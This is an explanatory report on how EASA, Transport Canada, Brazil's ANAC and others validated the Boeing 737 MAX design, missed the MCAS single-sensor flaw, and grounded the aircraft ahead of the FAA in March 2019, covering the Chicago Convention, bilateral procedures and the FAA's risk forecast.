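# How foreign aviation regulators reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX for themselves instead of relying on US certification

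## How countries accept each other's aircraft approvals, and what went wrong with the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a narrow-body airliner that first flew in 1967. Airlines began flying it in May 2017. By March 2019 two had crashed, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing all 346 people on board. In each case a false sensor reading activated flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

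Authorities in China, Europe, Canada and elsewhere grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. They acted before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the MAX and at first continued to call it safe, though some did so only hours before the FAA reversed its position. Several authorities, including the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Transport Canada and Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC), then examined Boeing's redesign for themselves before letting the aircraft carry passengers again.

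A country that imports an airliner usually accepts most of the safety work that the designing country's aviation authority has already done. A 1944 treaty and a set of bilateral agreements govern how far that acceptance goes.

### Type certificates and the duties of each country

A type certificate is the official finding that an aircraft design, rather than an individual aircraft, meets the safety rules. The first certificate comes from the home regulator, the aviation authority of the country with jurisdiction over the company responsible for the design (the State of Design). Boeing's home regulator is the FAA.

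A manufacturer that updates an old design can apply to amend its existing certificate instead of seeking a new one. Boeing did this in June 2012, when it asked the FAA and EASA to approve the first MAX model, the 737-8, as a derivative of the 737-800. Under certain conditions, parts that a new version inherits only have to meet the rules that applied when those parts were introduced. The MAX kept an old style of cockpit alerting system on this basis, although the latest rules would have led to a modern centralised one, according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

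Each individual aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness, which is the responsibility of the country where the aircraft is registered. Article 31 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, published by the United Nations as the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), requires every aircraft that flies internationally to have a certificate that its country of registration has either issued or "rendered valid", meaning accepted as equivalent to its own. Brazil can therefore choose to accept an American certificate for a MAX on the Brazilian register, but it is responsible for that decision.

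Article 33 covers aircraft visiting from other countries. If a US-registered MAX flies to São Paulo, Brazil has to recognise its American certificate of airworthiness, provided that the American requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets that minimum in Annex 8 to the convention. Annex 8 consists largely of broad objectives, so each state has to write its own detailed code to meet them or adopt another state's.

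The duty to accept applies to the certificate of an individual aircraft, not to the approval of a design. In 2000, when ICAO's Air Navigation Commission was bringing type certificates into Annex 8, it noted that the State of Design and the country of registration have independent responsibilities. It concluded that the rules on type certificates are not among the minimum standards that trigger recognition under Article 33. So Article 33 does not oblige any country to accept an FAA type certificate as proof that a design is safe enough for its own register.

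A state has less discretion over visiting aircraft, at least under that article. The proviso concerns how strict the requirements were, not how well the home regulator applied them, so it offers little help to a government that accepts American rules but suspects that the FAA misapplied them to one model. Other articles of the treaty give that government a stronger legal basis. Article 11 subjects foreign aircraft to local law on the operation of aircraft while they are in a state's territory. Article 9 lets a state temporarily prohibit flying over its territory, with immediate effect, in an emergency or for public safety, so long as it does not discriminate by nationality. The drafters of Article 9 seem to have had closed airspace in mind rather than a ban on one model, but a ban that covers every country's airlines at least meets the condition on nationality.

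### Validation and the agreements that limit it

A country is responsible for the aircraft on its register, so it needs a way to satisfy itself that a foreign design is safe. It does this through validation, in which its own regulator approves a design that the home regulator has already certified. The validating regulator could in principle repeat all the certification work, but in practice it mostly accepts the home regulator's findings, as bilateral agreements commit it to do.

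For American aircraft entering Europe, the framework is an aviation safety agreement between the US and the EU. The working detail is in FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2015), the edition that governed EASA's first validation of the MAX. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The American manufacturer sends its application for a European certificate to the FAA, which reviews it and forwards it to EASA. The package should describe all novel or unusual design features that the manufacturer or the FAA knows of at that point.
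2. EASA establishes which European rules apply, and adds special conditions where a novel feature falls outside them.
3. EASA picks out items for particular attention. These may be peculiar to the project, or matters that it scrutinises in every aircraft of a class, or points on which European rules have no American counterpart.
4. The FAA's system makes nearly all the remaining findings, including findings of compliance with European rules.
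5. EASA issues its certificate once the manufacturer has demonstrated and declared compliance with the European rules, the FAA has issued a statement that the design complies with them, and the FAA has issued its own certificate.

Under the procedures, EASA was to base its approval on the American system's evaluations, tests and inspections "to the maximum extent practicable", and could accept the FAA's statement alone as showing that a design complied. It still had to keep a general understanding of what the FAA was doing, and it kept what FAA and EASA call "sovereign authority" over certification in its own jurisdiction. But it needed overwhelming reasons to depart from the agreed principles, and had to give a technical explanation each time.

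A more practical weakness is that a validating authority needs to know what is new and what is dangerous to focus its review, and it learns much of this from the manufacturer and the home regulator. A description written at the time of application also cannot include changes engineers make later. The procedures call for continued communication during a project, which should help, but only if someone recognises that a change is worth mentioning.

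Canada's aircraft certification authority, Transport Canada Civil Aviation (TCCA), has a similar arrangement with the FAA, worded with even more trust. Under FAA and TCCA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2021), a finding that one authority makes under the other's rules is as valid as if the other had made it. Both also commit to eliminating duplicated work. This edition was too late to govern Canada's first validation of the MAX. An amendment to an earlier edition, FAA and TCCA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2015), came out eighteen months before the FAA certified the aircraft. The 2021 edition was published after both crashes, so the principle of mutual reliance evidently survived them. Some American products still need no Canadian approval, and others go through a streamlined validation, according to the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain Canadian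 Design Approvals* (2025).

It is reasonable for foreign authorities to rely on the home regulator, which follows a design for years and has the closest access to the company. An authority that repeated the whole review would need a comparable staff of specialists and would delay deliveries, and it would probably reach the same conclusions about most of the aircraft. Its engineers can do more good where the two sets of rules differ or where the design is new. But if the home regulator misses a hazard and the validating authorities rely on it for that item, they will miss the hazard too.

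Before the crashes, regulators were moving towards relying more on each other's approvals. In 2016 the FAA and EASA published a joint plan for a more risk-based approach to validation. Aviation Today (2017) reported that the next revision of their procedures would allow more approvals without technical involvement by the second authority, and that in certain cases this authority could issue a type certificate without technical review. The revision took effect on 22 March 2018, according to EASA's *FAQ n.44038*. From then on each side automatically accepted the other's approvals for all minor design changes and for many repairs and replacement parts. EASA had validated the first MAX model a year earlier, under the older and somewhat more demanding procedures, so these changes do not explain its approval.

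### Delegation

The FAA authorises a manufacturer's employees to make compliance findings on its behalf, a practice called delegation. During the certification of the MAX, it left many evaluations to Boeing employees. Delegation spares the regulator from having to employ enough specialists to check every component, and it makes use of the engineers who know the design best, although they also work for the company that wants the certificate.

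A regulator in Europe or Canada that relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX was also relying partly on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft. The US-EU procedures define a compliance determination as one made by either authority's "system", and they provide for delegated organisations as an ordinary part of certification. The FAA and EASA had to tell each other about significant changes in what they delegated and to what kinds of organisation, but they started by assuming that each side's system was sound. Under the current US-Canada text, findings by delegates are as valid as findings by the authorities themselves, as far as each country's rules permit.

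### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. In flight tests, Boeing found that their size and position tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. The rules require particular stability margins as an aircraft approaches a stall, which is when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Boeing added software called MCAS to provide the margin the MAX lacked. MCAS adjusted the horizontal stabilizer, the small movable wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

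MCAS was dangerous because it could operate when it should not. EASA later confirmed in flight tests that the MAX needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules, but that the aircraft remains stable without it and can fly and land safely.

MCAS detected a steep angle with an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage, and separate computers process their signals. The original MCAS design relied on only one sensor at a time, so a single faulty one was enough to activate the system.

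If the vane in use gives an angle that is far too high, MCAS responds as it would near a stall and trims the aircraft nose-down. The pilots can raise the nose with the electric trim switches, but once they release the switches, MCAS trims the nose down again because the false reading is still there. The cycle can continue until the crew move the stabilizer cutout switches, which disable the electric trim. They then have to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

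The pilots would have had to work this out amid several other alarms. The same false reading can activate the stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, and can make the captain's displayed airspeed and altitude differ from the first officer's. An alert that the two vanes disagreed should have pointed to the cause, but an error kept it from working on some aircraft.

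Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A manufacturer has to show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and Indonesian investigators found that the lower rating had allowed Boeing to do a less rigorous analysis. Boeing had also made assumptions about how pilots would handle an unintended activation, but the crews in the accidents, who had not been adequately trained on MCAS, did not react as it had assumed. EASA traced the reliance on a single sensor to weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment and in how it checked such assumptions. European engineers had little chance to catch the problem in their first validation, because neither Boeing nor the FAA had adequately flagged MCAS to them as new or critical.

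### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on the morning of 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea during its climb, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the day before, just after mechanics replaced an angle-of-attack sensor. On that flight the stick shaker ran from take-off to landing, and the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. After the third nose-down trim, the crew used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta safely. Maintenance staff then cleaned parts of the airspeed and altitude system, got a satisfactory result from a ground test, and returned the aircraft to service with the faulty sensor still fitted. The Indonesian investigators' final report, a year after the crash, listed 89 findings and nine contributing factors. The investigators thought a repair company had probably miscalibrated the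 sensor before it was fitted. Their findings also covered the design of MCAS, pilot training, the airline's safety management and the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA responded to the first crash with a binding order, called an emergency airworthiness directive, that changed the flight manual but not the software. The FAA warned crews that a single bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim and gave them a procedure for stopping it. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Shortly after lift-off the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3, and the left stick shaker started. The flight recorder registered four automatic nose-down commands, three of which moved the stabilizer, as the pilots trimmed against them. According to the Ethiopian investigators'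 preliminary report, which EASA summarised before the inquiry had finished, the crew carried out the runaway-stabilizer checklist and used the cutout switches, then found that the manual trim wheel was not working. They lost control about six minutes into the flight, and everyone on board died.

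## Deciding how much of a foreign approval to check: the first validations, 2012 to 2018

By the time of the Lion Air crash, EASA, Transport Canada and ANAC had all approved the MAX, and none had noticed that one faulty sensor could repeatedly force the plane's nose down. All three had reviewed the aircraft themselves, in some respects closely. But a validating authority examines only some subjects, so what it finds depends heavily on how it chooses them.

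### How EASA chose its subjects

The procedures that governed EASA's first MAX approval divide a validation into four phases. In the first, the manufacturer gives a general briefing, which FAA and EASA expected to last no more than two days, and the validating authority then decides which specialists it needs. In the second, the manufacturer presents the design in detail and must describe novel features, existing technology used in a new way, features that experience has shown to be hazardous, and any new method of showing that the aircraft meets a rule. The validating authority uses this information to draw up a list of "validation items", the subjects in which it takes a particular interest. In the third phase, it decides which findings on those subjects it will make itself, and in the fourth, both authorities complete their findings.

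Even for a listed subject, EASA had to justify keeping a finding for itself instead of leaving it to the FAA. The usual grounds were a new European rule that called for judgement, a novel feature, a new method of showing compliance, or a sensitive issue, such as an accident involving a similar design.

Much therefore depended on the list. Under the procedures, its first version is "defined based on the applicant's description of the design", but EASA could add to it. EASA kept a standing list of subjects to consider on every aircraft of a given class, which could include rules that its own risk analysis had singled out. It could also add items later if the design, or the assumptions behind its certification, departed from what the manufacturer had first presented. Its pilots could raise problems after a familiarisation flight, but those flights come late in a project, and the procedures bar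 pilots from using them to repeat the home regulator's tests. A flight with both sensors working would also have shown MCAS operating as Boeing intended, or not shown it at all.

Boeing applied for EASA's approval of the MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. By EASA's later account, its team concentrated during that period on the main novelties that Boeing and the FAA had highlighted, on new compliance questions, and on points where European and American rules differed. The team closely examined the installation of the new engines, the new cockpit displays and the spoilers, which are wing panels that Boeing had switched from mechanical to electronic control. It also looked at cybersecurity, the rules on electrical wiring, the consequences of a burst tyre or failed wheel, and how crews would manage unreliable airspeed readings.

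That account does not mention MCAS. EASA complained that the system "was not adequately highlighted" as novel or critical, which is a weaker charge than concealment because the system may still have been mentioned. But if Boeing had presented MCAS as a novel flight-control function, EASA would have had clear grounds to check its compliance itself instead of relying on the FAA.

EASA might still have missed the flaw. Its list of subjects included unreliable airspeed and wiring, yet it approved the aircraft with problems in both. After the crashes, EASA found that the unreliable-airspeed procedure from the time of its first validation gave crews too much to do, and that wiring to the stabilizer did not meet the separation rules. A reviewer who put MCAS on the list but accepted Boeing's hazard rating and assumptions about pilots might well have approved MCAS too.

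Still, the omission mattered. Jodi Diamant, a chief engineer at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney Canada, told Canadian MPs that if neither the manufacturer nor the home regulator identifies a risk, a validating authority is looking for "a needle in a haystack", with limited time to find it. Diamant was testifying in the inquiry that led to *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021), by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities.

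The manufacturer may also have a financial reason to describe a feature as routine. Gilles Primeau, a flight controls engineer, told the same inquiry that a higher hazard rating for MCAS would have meant simulator training for MAX pilots, which would have triggered a rebate of $1 million per aircraft.

### The Changed Product Rule

The choice of subjects also depended on how much of the MAX legally counted as new. Under the Changed Product Rule, which let the MAX keep some older standards, parts that the manufacturer changes, or that a change affects, generally have to meet current standards, and only inherited parts can be exempt.

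EASA classed the new engine installation as a significant change to the whole product. Even so, the MAX had to meet what EASA called a complex combination of modern and original requirements, and working out that combination was a major challenge.

Boeing kept the crew alerting system under this rule. It uses simple, independent warnings, each pointing the crew to one faulty system. EASA concluded that the many alerts in the two accidents had made it harder for the crews to identify the cause and respond in time.

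A reasonable argument for the rule is that an old system with millions of flights behind it comes with evidence that a new one lacks, and that replacing it can introduce new faults. EASA found that long experience with the previous 737 generation did not suggest that the alerting system was unsafe, although EASA's later tests had exposed several weaknesses. Manufacturers who testified in Canada also defended the rule. David Curtis, who ran the aircraft maker Viking Air, cited the Dash 8, a turboprop that had grown from 37 seats to 90 through a series of approved changes.

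But a part's good service record applies only to the systems it was used with. The angle-of-attack sensor had not changed much, but according to EASA, successive versions of the 737 relied more and more on its data. A false reading on an earlier 737 mostly caused misleading instrument displays and warnings, while on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, identified this weakness after the crashes. In a passage the Standing Committee quoted, the panel found that the rule lacked "an adequate assessment of how proposed design changes integrate with existing systems". It recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. Primeau thought this would have forced a closer look at MCAS. The committee went further and recommended full recertification of any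 critical system that connects to a new or modified component. Taken literally, that could cover much of an airliner, because so many of its systems exchange data, and it would defeat much of the purpose of a rule for derivatives.

Together, the rule and the validation procedures give a foreign regulator less reason to look at an inherited part, even though the parts around it have changed. If the home regulator accepts that a part is inherited, the part only has to meet its old standard, and the manufacturer is unlikely to include it in its presentation of what is new.

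### Brazil's list of differences

ANAC did pick out MCAS. In October 2017 its aircraft evaluation group went to Miami to assess Boeing's proposed training for pilots moving from the 737-800 to the MAX. ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021), a revision of the January 2018 original, lists an initial team of a chairman, an evaluator pilot and a pilot who served as the test subject. The group compared the MAX with the 737-800, its base aircraft.

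ANAC's report listed more than 60 differences, including MCAS, which the FAA's own report on training for the MAX did not mention. In March 2019, ANAC said it had required training on MCAS and had wanted evidence of this training before the aircraft began operating in Brazil. Gol was the only Brazilian airline that flew the model.

Part of the explanation may be that ANAC was listing the differences between the two models. An engineer choosing which design features to examine looks for what is new or dangerous, and relies on the manufacturer's judgement of both. A list of differences should include any feature that has changed, even if the manufacturer considers it harmless. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA also compared the two models for training purposes and still left MCAS out.

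It may also have helped that ANAC did its own evaluation. Transport Canada, the FAA and EASA had evaluated the training jointly in 2016 and 2017. A joint evaluation saves effort but exposes all the regulators involved to the same omissions. Scott Wilson, head of flight operations at the Canadian airline WestJet, later told MPs that it was unusual for training materials to leave out a system like MCAS.

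ANAC's success was limited. It noticed that MCAS existed and that pilots should know about it, but it did not find that the system relied on a single sensor, and it let the MAX into service with that design. A training evaluation was unlikely to find the flaw because it establishes what pilots need to learn about an aircraft and largely takes the design as given. It is also unclear how much the training would have helped in an emergency, since the Ethiopian crash came four months after the FAA had warned crews about repeated nose-down trim and told them how to stop it.

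### What Transport Canada asked and left open

Transport Canada approved the 737-8 on 23 June 2017, about three months after EASA. Its test pilots had flown the aircraft on 9 November 2016, and the flight led to concern papers, which Transport Canada sends when it does not understand or accept how a home regulator reached a conclusion. A concern paper stays open until Transport Canada receives a satisfactory answer, and two from this flight were still open when it approved the MAX.

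The earlier of the two, dated 12 May 2017, was about stalls. American rules allow a test pilot to treat an aircraft as stalled when the nose drops and the pilot cannot readily stop it. The MAX has a feature that makes the control column heavier to pull as a stall approaches. Boeing and the FAA had proposed that pilots stop pulling once they felt the extra force, without trying to stop the nose from falling. The Canadian pilots flew the test this way but thought this went against the American standard. The objection makes sense because a pilot who does not try to hold the nose up has not shown that it could not be held up.

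Transport Canada asked the FAA to explain the technique, noting that neither the FAA nor Boeing had shared the logic behind it. An MP later read out more of the paper at a hearing, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. According to that passage, the FAA's approach differed from the one Canada used on its own aircraft, and even from what the FAA had used on the Boeing 787.

David Turnbull, Transport Canada's director of national aircraft certification, told the same committee that Transport Canada wanted to know whether the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, only helped pilots to identify a stall or protected the aircraft from one (*Evidence*, 2020). The answer mattered because the design of a protection system would have to meet a much higher standard of integrity.

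The other paper, dated 2 June 2017, concerned the automatic flight controls. During a rapid descent, the aircraft had unexpectedly raised its nose, left the altitude the pilots had selected and begun to climb. Boeing replied that it had designed the aircraft to do this. In an emergency descent, the system held its target speed more aggressively and dropped its normal altitude protections. Transport Canada feared that the behaviour would surprise crews who were already busy, doubted that training could make up for something pilots would rarely see, and still questioned whether the design met either country's rules. The problem was separate from MCAS, but both involved automation that did something unexpected in an emergency and left the crew to deal with it.

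Both papers contained the same paragraph about timing. Boeing had asked for approval in June 2017 so that it could meet its delivery commitments. Transport Canada would therefore take up the questions while validating the next model, the 737-9, "to avoid delivery delays to our operators".

Turnbull and Nicholas Robinson, the head of civil aviation at Transport Canada, defended this decision. They told the Standing Committee that concern papers are common, that delivery dates help set priorities but do not determine the outcome, and that Transport Canada would not approve an aircraft while a paper about a serious safety risk was still open. Turnbull described the stall paper as a question about Boeing's method and said Transport Canada had not discovered a defect.

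This is a fair description of the stall paper, but it is hard to be sure that an unanswered question is harmless when the answer determines how robust a system has to be. The defence fits the flight-control paper less well, because in that case Transport Canada already had Boeing's explanation and had written that it found the behaviour worrying and possibly non-compliant.

Accounts differ on how much the Canadians learned about MCAS. Turnbull testified that Transport Canada asked about the system in 2016, was told how it worked and was satisfied at the time, but did not get a full explanation. The trade publication World of Aviation reported that the test pilots found the anti-stall system unusual but did not realise it was MCAS. The Canadian radio station CKOM reported that Boeing and the FAA never directly answered the questions from the 2016 debriefing. Turnbull said that a satisfactory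 reply to the stall paper eventually arrived. According to openparliament.ca, an MP at another hearing quoted the delivery paragraph from a concern paper dated 22 November 2018, which suggests that the correspondence continued after the Lion Air crash.

According to Turnbull, the reply confirmed that the system only identified stalls. If so, waiting for it would probably not have stopped the approval, and might even have reassured Transport Canada about a dangerous design. The best argument for waiting is that a longer exchange might have revealed what MCAS could do when it failed. Turnbull insisted that Transport Canada had made the right decision on the information it had, since "a validating authority will always be subject to the information we are provided".

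But Transport Canada also had some evidence about the quality of that information. In June 2016 it had written to the FAA that Boeing was departing from standard methodology without explaining why. On 16 June 2017, a week before the approval, it wrote that Boeing's answers to an earlier letter were contradictory. Neither document showed that the MAX was unsafe, but they gave Transport Canada a reason to check more of what Boeing was telling it. The Standing Committee later recommended that Transport Canada withhold approval until it has fully addressed all significant concerns.

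### Checking what is new or sampling what is routine

A validating authority has to leave most of an imported aircraft unexamined, so it must choose which parts to check. Robinson told MPs that Canada had put about 160,000 hours into certifying the C Series, a Canadian-designed airliner. By November 2020 it had spent some 15,000 hours on the proposed changes to the MAX alone.

A second opinion is more useful on a new feature than on a door latch that has worked for thirty years. A new feature has no service record, the existing rules may not fit it, and the home regulator may be judging it for the first time. MCAS was new to the 737, so a full and honest list of new features would have included it. This suggests that the principle of concentrating on new features was sound and that the disclosure was at fault. On this view, the remedy is to make manufacturers disclose more and to penalise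 them if they do not.

Disclosure can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. Engineers who have wrongly rated a function as low-risk have little reason to bring it up in a presentation to foreign regulators, so the regulators who might correct the mistake are less likely to hear about it.

The validating authority could instead check some of the work that everyone describes as routine. FAA and EASA had already accepted this in principle. Where each side accepted the other's approvals or findings without technical involvement of its own, their joint oversight board was to sample them periodically to confirm that this confidence was still justified. This sampling was a check on the other authority's system more than a search for hazards in a particular aircraft.

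Random sampling is much better at detecting widespread poor work than at catching an isolated error. Suppose that a hypothetical project involves 1,000 routine findings and the foreign regulator rechecks 20 of them at random. If exactly one finding is wrong, the regulator has a 2% chance of picking it. If 100 are wrong, it has about an 88% chance of picking at least one.

The problems with Boeing's safety assessments seem to have been fairly widespread. After the crashes, EASA reviewed the hazard assessments for six systems. It found no unsafe conditions, but enough shortcomings to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice, and it concluded that the methodological problems with MCAS were not an isolated case. Checking a modest sample of Boeing's safety assessments in 2016 might therefore have revealed such problems, even if the sample had left out MCAS. EASA's later reviewers,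 though, had the advantage of knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

Sampling also burdens the manufacturer. Turnbull warned that if every authority interpreted the same rule differently, a company would in effect have to recertify its aircraft each time someone asked a question. The US-EU procedures discouraged both authorities from ruling on the same standard without "a justifiable benefit", and the benefit of a random check is hard to specify in advance.

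Sampling becomes more important as authorities accept more of each other's work without checking it, as the FAA and EASA were doing by 2018, because they have fewer other chances to notice a decline in standards. Reliance also builds up from one model to the next. EASA approved the 737-9 in October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, based partly on its work on the 737-8.

A regulator might do better to choose which routine items to check by the consequences of getting them wrong. It could start with a complete list of differences, as ANAC did, and pick out every function that can move a control surface without a pilot's command. It could then ask what single failure would set each one off, which for MCAS would have been one faulty angle-of-attack sensor. This would take far less work than a second certification, and the regulator would not need the manufacturer to tell it which functions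 were novel.

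## Deciding to ground the aircraft before the home regulator does

After the Lion Air crash, foreign authorities at first followed the FAA. EASA endorsed the FAA's emergency directive of 7 November 2018 and published it the same day. Canada adopted the directive and also required additional crew training, which no other country did at the time, according to Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*. But Indonesia's regulator also spoke of additional training after the crash, so Canada may not have been the only one.

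Because the directive left the software as it was, safety depended on how reliably crews would respond until Boeing changed the design.

### The FAA's forecast of further crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated this risk using the agency's usual method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which forecasts how many accidents a known fault will cause if nobody corrects it. They forecast more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life, even with the November directive in force, according to the *Final Committee Report* of the US House Transportation Committee's investigation.

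The staff assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, that a crash would kill everyone on board and a few people on the ground, and that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. According to AIN (2019), a correct response meant reacting within 10 seconds amid all the other alarms. The House committee put the fleet's expected life at 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) put it at about 45 and gave the exact forecast as 15.4 accidents.

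The assumption about crews looks the weakest. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this. According to HSToday, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. If two crews in 100 had failed instead of one, the forecast would have roughly doubled.

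Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX as soon as it had this result. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents. But the forecast covered decades of flying without a repair, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a repair ready by July 2019. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would be one per 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. Even at its March 2019 size of 387 aircraft, the fleet would have flown only about 225 such years between December and July. On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the repair was about 2%.

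This rough calculation does not appear in the FAA's analysis, but it may help explain why an alarming total did not lead to a grounding. A 2% chance of losing a full airliner is still a large risk to accept for a fault the FAA already understood fairly well. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. He later wrote to the committee that it had known a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. Asked about the decision to let the MAX keep flying, he declined to call it a mistake but said "the result is not satisfactory", PBS reported.

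It is unclear how many people knew of the forecast. Staff presented it on 11 December 2018 to a review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told congressional investigators that he was not familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell them which other senior officials had known. In February 2019 Bahrami still described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". EASA's grounding orders of March 2019 cite the FAA's November 2018 directive and a later FAA notice, but not the forecast. The forecast came up at a public hearing in December 2019.

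Chinese officials asked the FAA and Boeing safety questions. They and Chinese pilots later complained of months of equivocal answers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*. After a second crash, an authority that has waited months for a clear explanation has less reason to expect one soon, although equivocal answers do not prove that an aircraft is dangerous.

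### From 10 to 13 March 2019

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on Sunday 10 March at 8:44 a.m. local time. About 19 hours later, at 9:00 a.m. on Monday in Beijing, China's regulator told Chinese airlines to stop commercial flights of the 737 MAX 8 by 6:00 p.m. The order covered 96 aircraft, about a quarter of those in service worldwide. The regulator pointed to similarities between the two crashes without asserting a common cause, and cited a principle of "zero tolerance for safety hazards", according to ch-aviation (2019).

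Indonesia grounded its aircraft the same day, pending inspections. In Brazil, Gol stopped flying the MAX that evening on its own initiative, while reiterating its confidence in Boeing.

The FAA was due to publish its response at 5:00 p.m. Washington time, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 Max 8 jets 'airworthy,' will act if safety issues found*. In its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), the agency told other authorities that it had received no data on which to draw conclusions or act. It also listed the changes Boeing was making to MCAS and said it expected to make them mandatory by April.

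On Tuesday 12 March, Singapore and Australia banned the aircraft. Britain followed at 1:00 p.m. London time, and France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands also acted that day. EASA's suspension for the whole EU took effect at 7:00 p.m. London time. About three hours later Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, said that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had provided data that would justify one. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, thought it was too early to determine the cause (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World*).

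Canada changed its position and grounded the MAX on Wednesday 13 March, after examining satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight. Canadian officials said the data showed possible but unproven similarities with the Lion Air flight, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reported. ANAC suspended the MAX in Brazil the same day, which changed little for Gol. The FAA grounded the aircraft at 3:00 p.m. in Washington, a few hours after Canada's announcement.

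Japan waited for the FAA to act before its transport ministry (MLIT) told foreign airlines on 14 March that they could no longer fly the MAX into Japanese airspace. The ministry's notice, *ボーイング式737-8型及び737-9型航空機の運航停止について* ("On the suspension of operation of Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 aircraft", 2019), gives the FAA's new findings and order as the reason.

### The legal means

A government needs one legal basis to ground the 737 MAX aircraft on its own register and another to stop foreign-registered ones from flying in its airspace. Authorities met these two requirements in several ways.

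| Authority | Instrument | Flights it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| China | Notice to domestic airlines | Commercial MAX 8 flights by Chinese airlines |
| United Kingdom | Safety directive under national air navigation law | UK-registered aircraft anywhere, and foreign-registered aircraft in UK airspace |
| EASA | Emergency airworthiness directive | All flights by aircraft subject to EU airworthiness rules, apart from limited ferry flights |
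| EASA | Safety directive to foreign airlines | Their commercial flights into, within or out of the EU |
| Canada | Notice to airmen, an official alert to pilots and airlines | Commercial flights in Canadian airspace |
| United States | Emergency order of prohibition | US airlines anywhere, and all operators in US territory |
| Japan | Refusal of flight permissions | Foreign airlines' flights to or over Japan |

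EASA needed two orders because its airworthiness directive did not apply to aircraft that other countries were responsible for. The first order, EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019), prohibited flights of both MAX models under EU airworthiness rules. On the line for any foreign directive on the same matter, EASA entered "None", since it had no American order to follow for this American aircraft. Four months earlier, it had endorsed the FAA's directive within a day.

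The second order, EASA's *Safety Directive* (2019), applied to foreign airlines. They need an EASA authorisation to fly commercially to the EU, and EASA used its power over authorised airlines to stop them using the MAX on those flights. The order did not cover non-commercial flights, such as flying an empty aircraft home.

The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 “MAX” and Boeing 737-9 “MAX” Limitation of Operations* (2019) covered both groups in one order. It said that the cause of the second crash was unknown and that the ban was a precaution based on the similarity of the two accidents. The authority also wanted assurance that the aircraft were "fully compliant with internationally recognised standards". This recalls the condition in Article 33 of the Chicago Convention about meeting the international minimum.

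These orders stopped flights without cancelling the design's approval, so an authority could act quickly and reverse its decision if the suspicion proved wrong. EASA called both of its orders interim. The first allowed each aircraft a single ferry flight of up to three legs, but EASA soon had to change this. Its *Airworthiness Directive* (2019), issued on 25 March, instead allowed ferry flights under individual permits and conditions approved by EASA.

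### The case for waiting

When Elwell defended the MAX on 12 March, nobody had yet analysed the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders, and officials were still discussing which country should read them. Aircraft of the same model can crash for unrelated reasons. The FAA had looked at data from airlines and pilots and found no systemic problem. Crews had a procedure for stopping MCAS, and new software seemed to be weeks away. If something else, such as a bomb or an engine failure, had caused the second crash, grounding the fleet over MCAS would have caused great disruption for little benefit.

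The home regulator also has reason to be careful because other regulators follow it, as Japan's did. A mistaken grounding by the FAA would have stopped 74 US-registered aircraft and probably many more abroad. If an agency grounded aircraft whenever two crashes looked alike in news reports, people might also take its orders less seriously.

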